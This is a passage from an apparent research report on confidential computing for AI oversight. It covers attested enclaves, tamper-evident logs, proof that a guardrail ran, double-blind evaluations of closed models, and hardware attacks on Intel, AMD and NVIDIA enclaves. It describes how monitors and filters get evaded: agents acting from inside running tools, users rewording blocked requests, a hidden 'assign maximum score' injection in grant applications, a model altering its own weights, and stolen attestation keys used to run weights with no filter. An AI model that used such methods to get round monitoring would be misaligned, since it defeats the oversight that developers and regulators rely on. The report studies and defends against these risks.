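Outsiders can check that secret weights haven't changed. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server inside the enclave hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation evidence. Anyone who has checked the server's code can trust the hash without seeing the weights. An auditor can also certify the safety-test scores of the weights with this hash, so a customer can check that the model now answering is the one that passed.

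Measuring every part is still not enough if an action can bypass the part that checks it. Duddu and colleagues tested 100 cases in which agents attempted forbidden operations on the computer. Their monitor stopped every attempt that passed through it but only 48% of those made from inside a tool that was already running, so it stopped 74% overall. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. But KNOX sets these restrictions separately for each prompt, after the virtual machine has started, and the hardware's report does not directly cover them. A verifier can check which restrictions KNOX was supposed to apply but can't confirm from the report that it applied them. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the restrictions to one of the processor's measurement registers in future work.

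### Logs that leave out the text

A log for the institute doesn't need to contain the doctor's question, and an entry could hold the time, a code number for the user, the filters' verdicts, the number of tokens, and hashes of the question and answer. To make tampering evident, KNOX links the hashes of its numbered entries in a chain, much as a measured boot extends its register, so removing, changing or reordering an entry changes the final value. KNOX puts that value into a hardware attestation report, so an auditor with the log and one report can check every entry offline. Producing a hardware report took about four milliseconds, and signing with a key kept in the enclave took about a tenth of a millisecond.

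The chain protects only what the enclave has already signed. If KNOX crashes, it loses the evidence still in memory, and verifiers treat a log without a valid final report as an unfinished run. A host could deliberately cause a crash to erase some entries it wants to hide, so the enclave should sign each entry before it releases the answer.

A hash hides a long, unusual text but not one that someone can guess. An official who suspects someone asked how to make ricin could hash likely wordings of the question and look for a match. The enclave can prevent this by adding a random number to the text before hashing it. It can give the number to the user, who can then use it to prove what they asked.

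Customers may also want receipts, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how one signature can cover many of them. With four customers, the enclave hashes each one's record to get *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, then signs *H*(*H*(*A*, *B*), *H*(*C*, *D*)), where *H* is the hash function. The third customer receives *C*, *D* and *H*(*A*, *B*), which is enough to recompute the signed value, but learns nothing about the other customers' records.

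The institute could receive weekly totals, such as how many requests the filter blocked, and check them against the log. If the number fell by half after an update, the institute would have reason to ask why. For individual cases, Gloria Z suggests sending flagged conversations to a second private AI system, which decides what to do about them. This keeps staff from reading people's messages, but it means one fallible model is checking another. To find out whether the filter was right, somebody has to read some of the text, and the agreement should specify who reads it, how much they read, and whether users are told.

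Logs and meters are less informative when the model runs outside the enclave. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway in an Amazon enclave that passed 30 requests to an outside model provider and returned a signed closing record for each. The relay stored no questions or answers, and setting up a session took milliseconds. But the usage figures came from the provider, so the signature does not prove how much work the model did. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for signing a provider's answers without requiring an enclave, and reports that the scheme cannot prove which weights produced an answer or rule out hidden prompts.

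These records also have no common format. *AI Identity* (2026) found that standards for the audit logs of AI agents are emerging but that none is broadly adopted, so a regulator overseeing several hosts may have to deal with several formats.

### A small case: scoring grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies these ideas to a public agency that uses a language model to help its reviewers score applications. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret because applicants would otherwise tailor their applications to the model. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the declared rubric to the application she sent.

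The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. When an application arrives, a program outside the enclave hashes the original file. An applicant might have written "assign maximum score" in white letters, so the program then strips out hidden text and metadata, records anything suspicious, and hashes the cleaned version. The enclave scores the cleaned version and signs a bundle that contains both hashes, a hash of the full prompt, the enclave's measurements, a timestamp and the scores.

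If the applicant appeals, an auditor compares her file with the first hash, repeats the cleaning to check the second, and compares the measurements with the published list. If someone at the agency had loaded last year's rubric, which gave young researchers fewer points, the measurements would not match and the auditor would find the error. But every check would pass if the approved rubric were itself unfair to young researchers, and Bicakci acknowledges that attestation does not show that an evaluation was fair or scientifically correct. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to do it. His paper presents a design and does not measure its speed or cost.

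### Proving that a filter ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of attesting a filter. In their scenario, a developer keeps an AI agent secret but claims that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checks its answers. A public program containing the filter code starts in an Amazon enclave and then loads the private agent. Each answer can come with an attestation that covers the public program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Jin and colleagues altered the filter code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the answer in 100, and the user's check detected every change.

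The filters and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run in the enclave than on an ordinary machine. Producing an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about five. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent. That ratio compares two small machines without GPUs, so it is probably a poor guide to the added cost for a data centre that already runs its model on a protected GPU server.

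Duddu and colleagues report a much smaller overhead for KNOX, under 1%, but that figure covers only what KNOX adds to a model already running in an enclave. It includes the record-keeping and signing but not the time the judge model takes to produce a verdict.

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the content filter's model ran on an outside service, which the program in the enclave contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore covered the code that called the filter but not the filter's weights. That gap would matter to a safety institute, so in the invented case the classifier would have to run inside the enclave and be measured. The hardware doesn't measure the private agent either, and an agent that can run commands inside the enclave may be able to get around the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only agents that consist of written prompts. Because the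 filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test wordings on a copy until one gets through.

A similar method works for a system prompt. Duddu and He have the enclave sign a hash that links the system prompt, the model, the inputs and the output, and separately sign the result of a monitoring model's check on the output. The owner publishes a hash of the secret prompt in advance, so customers can later confirm that the owner hasn't changed the prompt, although they can't tell whether it was a good one.

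### When the filter is wrong

The content filter that Jin and colleagues used was Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose classifier from Meta. On their test messages, it recognised 54% of the unsafe ones and 89% of the safe ones. Suppose that the data centre in the invented case handles 100,000 requests a day, that 100 of them seek harmful help, and that its filter is exactly as accurate:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
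|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 10,989 | 88,911 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 11,043 | 88,957 | 100,000 |

The enclave can validly attest all 100,000 decisions, including the 46 misses and the 10,989 false alarms. Only about one in 200 blocked requests was harmful. In the original test, 59% of the messages the filter flagged were unsafe, but the published figures imply that more than a fifth of all test messages were, compared with one in a thousand here.

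Adding an output filter with the same accuracy would stop more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. If the two filters made their mistakes independently, about 21 of the 100 harmful requests would get past both, and the share of harmless requests blocked would rise from 11% to 21%. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since a request worded in code may get an answer in code, so the real improvement would be smaller.

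Users can also reword a blocked request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 46% chance of getting through, a user would succeed at least once in three attempts 84% of the time. The parties could add an exact rule that suspends any account after three blocked requests in a day, and the enclave would enforce it perfectly. But a doctor who sends 30 harmless questions a day would have about three of them blocked by mistake, so the rule would suspend a large share of the hospital's staff. A filter built specifically for pathogens would probably do better than a general one. The institute's tests before signing should therefore include a hospital's ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones.

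## What happened when developers and evaluators tried it?

Large developers have tried testing a closed model with an outsider's secret questions. OpenMined ran a rehearsal with stand-in assets in 2024 and supplied the software for two tests of a real Google model in 2026. The plan in all three trials was to approve a test, run it and shut the enclave down, so none put a model into service under shared rules.

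### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In the 2024 trial, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute set out to run the institute's test on a model supplied by Anthropic, without either organisation handing its material to the other. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI published in 2019, as a stand-in for its closed models. The institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, as a stand-in for its confidential datasets.

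Each organisation set up a server on its own machines to hold its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave, a third system on Microsoft's Azure cloud, combined an AMD SEV-SNP processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Before the three systems could exchange data, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services checked the enclave's attestation. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever does.

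Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the computation and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Trask and colleagues blame even this delay on immature software. The remaining 26 minutes and 52 seconds were human work, more than five minutes for each row of data. The time per row would fall quickly in a larger test, because reviewers approve a program once, however many questions it includes.

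The timing covers only the call. Trask and colleagues had also planned to assess how long each organisation took to get internal permission to take part, but they published no figure. For a company with a real model at stake, getting permission could easily be the longest stage.

The stand-ins were enough to show that the parts worked together. Staff at two organisations could install the software, connect it to an enclave at a third location, agree on a program and get the result to the right person. This was useful to know in 2024, when NVIDIA's GPU enclaves were still in public beta.

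But the trial run used GPT-2, and a leak of that model would have harmed no one, so the reviewers had little reason to argue over a suspicious line of code. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected), which Anthropic would presumably not allow with its own models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial run did not achieve the main goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

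### Gemini and the unseen questions

Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini model and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. MLCommons' medical platform, MedPerf, had already tested encrypted medical imaging models in the same type of Google enclave, but combining a large developer's closed language model with another organisation's secret benchmark was new.

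The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists it as a closed-weight model with a preview dated 17 June 2025, so it was 14 months old when Google announced the tests. The announcements call it "frontier class". Its weights were secret, but Google surely had more valuable secrets to protect.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested it in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI is a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not evaluate themselves, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content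 that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Published accounts describe AVERI's test in much more detail.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards.

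The enclave was a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and a single H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into it at the start. If they all fitted on the GPU, the published hardware description reveals that the model takes up less than 80 gigabytes. Google's own server program ran the model and received prompts through a channel that connects programs on the same machine.

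In their technical report on the 2026 tests, Trask and colleagues describe much the same steps as in 2024, with attestation and approval by both sides before the run. But the parties can skip the mock versions when the model has a standard interface, and each party uploads its model or prompts together with its code, before the other side has approved that code. They rely on PySyft to run nothing until both have agreed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the opposite order in AVERI's test, with approval first and the confidential material afterwards. That seems safer, because a party that refuses has not yet sent any confidential material.

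Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its own staff judged them, whereas AILuminate normally uses a set of specially trained AI models as judges. Using people outside the enclave hid AVERI's marking entirely from Google and was simpler to set up inside the enclave, which only had to produce text. Marking 12,000 answers this way would be slow. Human marking also meant that whole answers left the enclave, instead of the summary scores in Trask and colleagues' general design. Whole answers reveal more about a model than a score does, but Google's customers receive such answers from its API every day.

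Neither the technical report nor Google's announcement gives the number of prompts or any scores, so readers can't tell how large AVERI's test was or how well Gemini did. The technical report also doesn't give the time it took to agree on the test, so readers can't compare it with the 28 minutes in 2024.

The technical report also describes no check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. Some published numbers would have helped to answer this. AVERI could send a few thousand of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and Google's ordinary API, then compare how often each gave an unsafe answer. If the models are the same, the two rates should be close. This wouldn't reveal anything confidential, since the prompts are already public.

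### What AVERI had to take on trust

Because of Google's proprietary routines, AVERI did not inspect some of the code for running Gemini, and the allow-list check on hidden code did not cover it either. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

The exemption matters because the program that runs a model has to read the prompts. Attestation could show AVERI that a particular file from Google was running, but not what every routine in that file did. A routine written to leak the prompts would still need a way to send them out of the enclave, and other parts of the software may well have blocked that. But AVERI would then depend on those parts, most of which also came from Google.

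One of them was the enclave's operating system. Google publishes its source code and the measurements that a verifier should expect, and outsiders have validated the process that derives the measurements from the code. But that process uses private signing keys, so someone who compiles the code without Google's keys gets a file with a different hash. AVERI could compare the enclave's measurement with Google's published value, but it couldn't rebuild the system to confirm that the value came from the published code.

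Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues say this increased the trust the parties had to place in Google. Their general scheme avoids this dependence through independent verification and reproducible builds. The technical report is therefore best read as a design for double-blind tests and an account of a test that fell somewhat short of that design.

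They promise to return to all three problems in future work, and none of them looks like a fundamental limit. Replacing the proprietary routines would probably be the most expensive, because companies write such routines to make their models faster, and Google would have to maintain a second, slower version just for evaluators.

### How separate were the parties?

The argument that a cloud provider and a chip's manufacturer would have to collude against the user is reassuring if they are different companies with little reason to do so, but less so if the cloud provider is also the company from which the evaluator wants to hide its questions.

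| Role | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI's test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, with prompts from MLCommons |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Makers of the protected chips | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA's attestation software in the enclave |
| Software for joint approval | OpenMined | OpenMined |

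The 2024 rehearsal, which used worthless assets, therefore divided roles better than the 2026 test, which used valuable ones. In 2024 Anthropic would have needed help from at least Microsoft to see the institute's questions. In 2026 Google might not have needed help from Intel or NVIDIA. It could have hidden a leak in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, published the measurement of an altered operating system as the correct one, or had its attestation service approve a machine that should have failed.

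There is no evidence that Google did any of this, and it had little reason to. It would have gained only some prompts for an old model, and being discovered would have done it great harm. But this argument rests on Google's incentives and reputation, which evaluators also rely on when a company promises not to log their questions. Google could not see the prompts and responses without deliberately subverting its own system, a qualification OpenMined omits when it writes that Google DeepMind "was unable to see" them.

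That is still better than a promise. With an ordinary API, one wrong logging setting could accidentally put the questions into the next model's training data, whereas in the enclave someone at Google would have had to build a leak on purpose. Trask and colleagues also cite evidence that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more, so preventing accidental leaks should matter more as models grow. The setup in the Gemini test is already quite good protection for a benchmark whose owner mainly fears carelessness.

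Isaac and colleagues have more sensitive uses in mind, such as cybersecurity evaluations and tests by government bodies. A government that wants to keep questions about biological weapons from a foreign company has to consider deliberate misuse as well as carelessness. It would probably want to use an enclave on a cloud that the model's owner doesn't control, and to check the chipmakers' signatures itself.

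The arrangement suited Google much better. Its weights never left its own cloud, so it had to worry only about the test code and PySyft. PySyft is open source, and Google's engineers could review AVERI's code before it ran. The 2024 trial put a model on another company's cloud, but the model was GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Neither trial therefore tested whether an enclave can protect closed weights in a data centre run by someone else, the harder claim on which the invented case depends.

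The people involved also had existing ties. The technical report has 30 authors, and 15 of them list Google as an affiliation, including the first author, Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Four of the 30 are from AVERI, two from MLCommons and one from the Singaporean institute. OpenMined names Google as an early funder of PySyft, and thanks AVERI's founder and one of the Google authors for guiding the software over the years.

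Google and Google DeepMind, like AVERI, belong to the MLCommons working group on AI risk, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Its members drew up AILuminate's hazard categories and its criteria for an unsafe answer. Google may therefore have known in general how AVERI would judge the model, though not the prompts, which outside suppliers wrote under strict non-disclosure terms. Trask and colleagues say that the working groups did not share the prompts "broadly" with members, which does not rule out that some members saw them.

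None of this is improper, since a first trial needs people who know and like each other enough to get through the paperwork. But everyone involved wanted the trial to succeed, and the published accounts describe nobody whose job was to break in or cheat. A useful next test would be to ask a team at Google to try to extract the prompts and a team at AVERI to try to extract the weights, by any legal means.

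### Approving a test and governing a service

The strongest result of the 2026 tests is that at least three organisations with different ideas of what must stay secret could agree on a computation, though it took much effort and some compromise over the code. This partly answers the question from 2024 of whether such organisations could agree at all. Google put its own weights in an enclave running OpenMined's software, and two outside bodies entrusted their unreleased questions to it. OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with engaging seriously with unfamiliar technology.

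That effort is still the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues conclude, as they did after the rehearsal, that legal agreements and code review hold these tests back more than hardware speed does. Participants in 2024 had asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for an encrypted connection, so that they would not have to study every technical detail. Such an indicator was still a long-term goal in 2026.

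A single green padlock symbol would make tests easier to arrange, but it could hide the details that mattered most in AVERI's case. AVERI knew about the exemption for Google's code and agreed to it. Under a padlock system, the set-up would either have failed the check entirely or passed with the exemption hidden. An evaluator would be better off with a short list of exceptions, each of which it has to accept separately.

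Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results the public sees. Trask and colleagues begin their technical report with the example of a leading developer that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the one that scored best. A developer could do much the same with double-blind tests by taking several versions to several evaluators. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree in advance on which version counts and who may publish the score. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, so it would have known if Google had suppressed a bad result.

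Controlling a deployed model requires much more than these trials attempted. In the invented case, the company, the data centre and the safety institute are bound by their agreement for years. Neither trial included an update to an approved program, a key that had to be renewed or withdrawn, a vote that one side lost, or a host that wanted to break the rules. If AVERI had refused to approve the code, the only consequence would have been a missed test, whereas an institute that refuses to approve a new filter may interrupt a hospital's service and will come under pressure to approve it.

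Google also kept its own copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and could go on changing and selling the model whatever the result.

The method also doesn't yet cover the largest models, which no longer fit on one machine. Trask and colleagues want to extend it to clusters of many machines with encrypted connections. After the 2024 trial, they warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such clusters might leak proprietary information about a model, a risk that can't be tested on one GPU.

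They also speculate that attestation could help contain highly capable models, because if a model under test tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But in attestation as they describe it, the hardware measures each layer of software as it loads, so a later change in memory would not affect the measurements. Stopping the model would take extra software that keeps measuring while the model runs and that the model cannot switch off.

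### The agreement with the US government

OpenMined also has a partner in the US government. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the standards agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential for commercial, data protection or national security reasons. They will use PySyft and whatever OpenMined develops after it.

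The announcement names no model to test, no developer that has agreed to take part and no deadline, and it doesn't mention enclaves. Its examples of what to measure are AI's effects on the workforce and productivity, which suggests that the centre is at least as interested in access to other organisations' private data as in access to closed weights. NIST expects the findings to inform voluntary standards and recommendations. Such a standard could specify which of the exceptions in the Gemini test evaluators should accept, but it would not oblige a developer to give them access.

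## Can the hardware protections be broken?

Researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves several times, and they have got around NVIDIA's protection by attacking the processor paired with the GPU. Some attacks require only running a program on the same machine, others require control of the host's operating system or firmware, and the cheapest recent ones require opening the server. In the invented case, the data centre's staff have all three kinds of access to their own machines.

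### From a program on the same machine

In 2018 the Foreshadow attack showed that software alone could read the contents of Intel SGX enclaves, including the keys that sign attestation reports, sometimes without administrator rights. Intel changed the processors' internal code and renewed the keys, and verifiers had to stop trusting machines without the update.

Most recent attacks need more access than that. One exception is an attack on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which let a host divide a GPU among several customers. *PAGE404* (2026) reports a way through the barrier between those customers. The paper's reviewers thought it was the first security analysis of that barrier, but they noted that the attack did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs and might not work on other designs. The barrier is separate from confidential mode, and the data centre can avoid the problem by giving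 the model a whole GPU.

### From the host's own system

Intel and AMD design their enclaves to withstand a hostile administrator, so an attack that needs only an administrator's powers defeats a protection the vendor promises. Several such attacks have succeeded against AMD's SEV-SNP.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) presents an attack that lets a host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access or special equipment, and Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. Two related attacks, RMPocalypse (2025) and StackWarp (2026), let a host interfere with what a protected virtual machine does. A third, EntrySign, lets an attacker load altered microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), AMD has responded to such flaws with updates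 that also raise the version numbers in attestation reports. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (Thomas-Krenn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 AMD disclosed another flaw that lets a malicious hypervisor undermine SEV-SNP's integrity protection.

Shen and Qin's own attack is harder to repair. It works on AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator rights and the ability to reinstall old firmware, which a server's remote management tools can provide, but doesn't have to buy any equipment. The attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

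AMD had built in a defence against flaws in old firmware. The chip gives each firmware version a different seed, which it computes from the next higher one:

*S(n)* = *H*(*S*(*n* + 1))

The chain starts from the root seed at version 255, the highest possible. Suppose version 3 has a flaw and version 4 fixes it. Someone who breaks version 3 learns *S*(3) but cannot reverse the hash to find *S*(4), so a verifier that requires version 4 is safe. But someone with the root seed can compute every value in the chain and sign reports for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released.

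AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first half of the attack a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is impossible on modern firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second half, which extracts the seed, needed no action because it depends on the first. But Shen and Qin found that nothing on a Milan chip stops the host from going back to the old firmware, because the flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. A host could extract the seed under the old firmware and then present reports that list the newest version. Later generations check their firmware in a way that blocks the first half of the attack. A model owner's only safe policy is probably to refuse all Milan machines.

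Recent host-level results on Intel's hardware mostly concern side channels. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) revived single-stepping, in which the host makes a protected virtual machine advance one instruction at a time, so that the leaked information is much more precise. Intel had blocked all known single-stepping methods in version 1.5.06 of its TDX software, but the new method succeeded more than 99.99% of the time.

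Side channels can also expose a model. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights by observing how encrypted memory changed. AMD has since added a feature to its newer processors that hides the ciphertext from the host.

The size of a very large model gives some protection against slow leaks of the weights, but not against a leak of their key. At a thousand bytes a second, copying a trillion-byte model would take about 32 years, while copying *K*, the 32-byte key to the weights, would take a few hundredths of a second. The host already has the encrypted file, so it would need only *K* to decrypt the weights.

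### With hands on the hardware

Physical attacks long seemed too expensive for most attackers. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with access to a server could learn a lot from the traffic between its processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, and they say a hobbyist could do the same with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

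The table shows the four main physical attacks since then. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | What it affects | Cost of equipment | What failed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Memory integrity and attestation | AMD issued updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 | On Intel, memory and an attestation key; on AMD, attestation | Both call it out of scope |
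| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | On Intel, attestation keys; on AMD, secrets inside a virtual machine | Both call it out of scope |

According to De Meulemeester and Wilke's *BadRAM* (2025), the BadRAM attack needs access to a memory module only once, so a supplier or a repair technician could carry it out. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, adds that compromised firmware could do the same without anyone touching the module. AMD's notice lists the flaw's severity as only 5.3 out of 10, although it let an attacker run a tampered virtual machine that still passed attestation. On Intel's processors, BadRAM revealed only patterns of memory writes, according to heise online's *BadRAM*.

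AMD responded by checking the memory when the machine starts. Members of the same team then built Battering RAM, which becomes active only after that check. According to an abstract of their talk, reproduced by cysecstream (2026), Battering RAM bypassed attestation on fully updated AMD systems and extracted the key that SGX relies on for attestation.

Attackers can extract a key in less than an hour. WireTap took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a host has but a burglar usually wouldn't.

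Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. On AMD processors, they extracted the signing keys of a program running inside a protected virtual machine, which breaks confidentiality but does not by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports. In its timeline, Unmitigated Risk says that TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys from AMD's processors, but the researchers do not claim this.

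The common weakness is in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which reveals when a value repeats. Intel's older SGX for desktop computers did not have this problem, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The change in encryption allowed Intel to protect a terabyte, which made possible the large enclaves that AI models need. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption on existing chips.

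### What about NVIDIA's GPUs?

Schneier writes that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers. In NVIDIA's case, Chuang and colleagues got around the protections without reading a protected GPU's memory. They used their stolen Intel key to fake the confidential virtual machine and presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer. The checks passed while their own GPU ran the work unprotected. An owner who checks both reports therefore also has to check that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine.

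A GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, so the cheap devices that attach to ordinary memory modules don't fit. No attack on the confidential mode of Blackwell, NVIDIA's current GPU generation, seems to have become public by early October 2026. This is only weak evidence that the mode is secure. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of Blackwell servers and assumed the security guarantee holds. Gu and colleagues examined security and reported their findings to NVIDIA, but they studied the previous generation.

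### Reading one enclave, or faking any enclave

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory gets whatever it holds at the time, which could be a few customers' prompts or the key to the weights. But the attack has to reach the machine that runs the model, so an owner can avoid it by keeping the weights off vulnerable machines.

Stealing an attestation key is worse, because the thief can then sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist. In the toy example, the approved filter gives the measurement 05. The forged report contains 05, the broker's nonce and a public key that belongs to the thief's ordinary computer. The broker checks the signature, follows the certificates back to Intel and finds nothing wrong, so it encrypts *K* with the thief's public key and sends it. The thief can then decrypt the weights, copy them and run them with no filter, without having attacked the machine that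 runs the model.

If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and pretend to be one of the data centre's machines. When many machines share a secret, breaking the least guarded one may also be enough. Chuang and colleagues attacked one enclave on Secret, a blockchain network, and obtained the master key that every participating enclave held. A service that gives the same *K* to forty enclaves has the same weakness.

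The methods for sharing control also depend on attestation. If the owner and the institute each hold a share of *K*, both will send their shares to a fake enclave that appears to run the approved software. An institute with a veto over the filter will see a valid report showing the right filter while an unfiltered copy answers customers. Every signature and vote would still be correct, but the agreement would no longer control what the model does.

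With Fabricked or BadRAM, the host can present false attestation reports by tampering with a particular machine, and an update can stop the attack. A stolen key, by contrast, keeps working on other machines until verifiers stop accepting it.

### Are physical attacks the vendor's problem?

Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop attackers who can open the server. Intel says it stated this limit in a 2021 paper. Against a physical attacker, its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering, so Intel did not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 to the affected range, and keeps the same position. AMD plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments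 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both notices refer to the threat model AMD published for SEV-SNP.

Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors documented these limits, but object that many people use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access. For example, BuilderNet uses Intel TDX to protect Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users without being detected. Users had been reassured that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment, but the researchers disproved this with a cheap device.

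The vendors' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator. A large provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and few of its employees could attach a device to a particular customer's server unnoticed.

In the invented case, the host owns the building, controls the operating system and employs the guards, so it can take a server out of service for a week without being questioned. It could spend $1,000 or much more on equipment to steal the weights and still profit. TDX and SEV-SNP therefore don't protect the weights' owner from a determined host, by the vendors' own account. They do protect the owner from most of the host's employees, from network intruders, and from a host that is curious or careless but unwilling to steal. AVERI was in a similar position to the owner when it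 tested Gemini, because Google owned the machine that held AVERI's questions.

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover Fabricked or the attack by Shen and Qin, which need only control over the host's software. AMD claims that SEV-SNP withstands an attacker with that control.

### Patches and minimum versions

Patches can restore trust after software and firmware flaws if the owner can tell from the attestation report that the host has installed them. AMD designed its fix for EntrySign this way. According to the server maker MiTAC Computing, a confidential virtual machine can check in its attestation report that the fix is active. The owner can then raise the minimum version the broker accepts.

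AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a flaw in the firmware that manages protected virtual machines. It lists a separate bit that shows whether a machine has the fix, and says that the update for Milan processors left the bootloader's version number unchanged. A broker that compared only that number would treat fixed and vulnerable machines alike.

Updates also pass through several companies, since AMD gives firmware to computer makers first and customers have to get the finished update from them (AMD, 2026). AMD released the main fixes for the firmware flaw in November and December 2025, but Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the public bulletin to 11 August 2026. For about eight months, an owner who relied on public bulletins would not have known to demand the fix. Vendors normally keep quiet while hosts update, because a bulletin also informs attackers.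 But in the invented case, the host might learn of a flaw before the owner does.

Patches do little against the physical attacks. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, says the attack shows that the hardware is still exposed after the fixes for BadRAM. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers think no software or firmware update can fix it. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM. But TEE.fail succeeded on fifth-generation Xeons, because it only has to read the ciphertext, not change anything in memory.

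### Revocation

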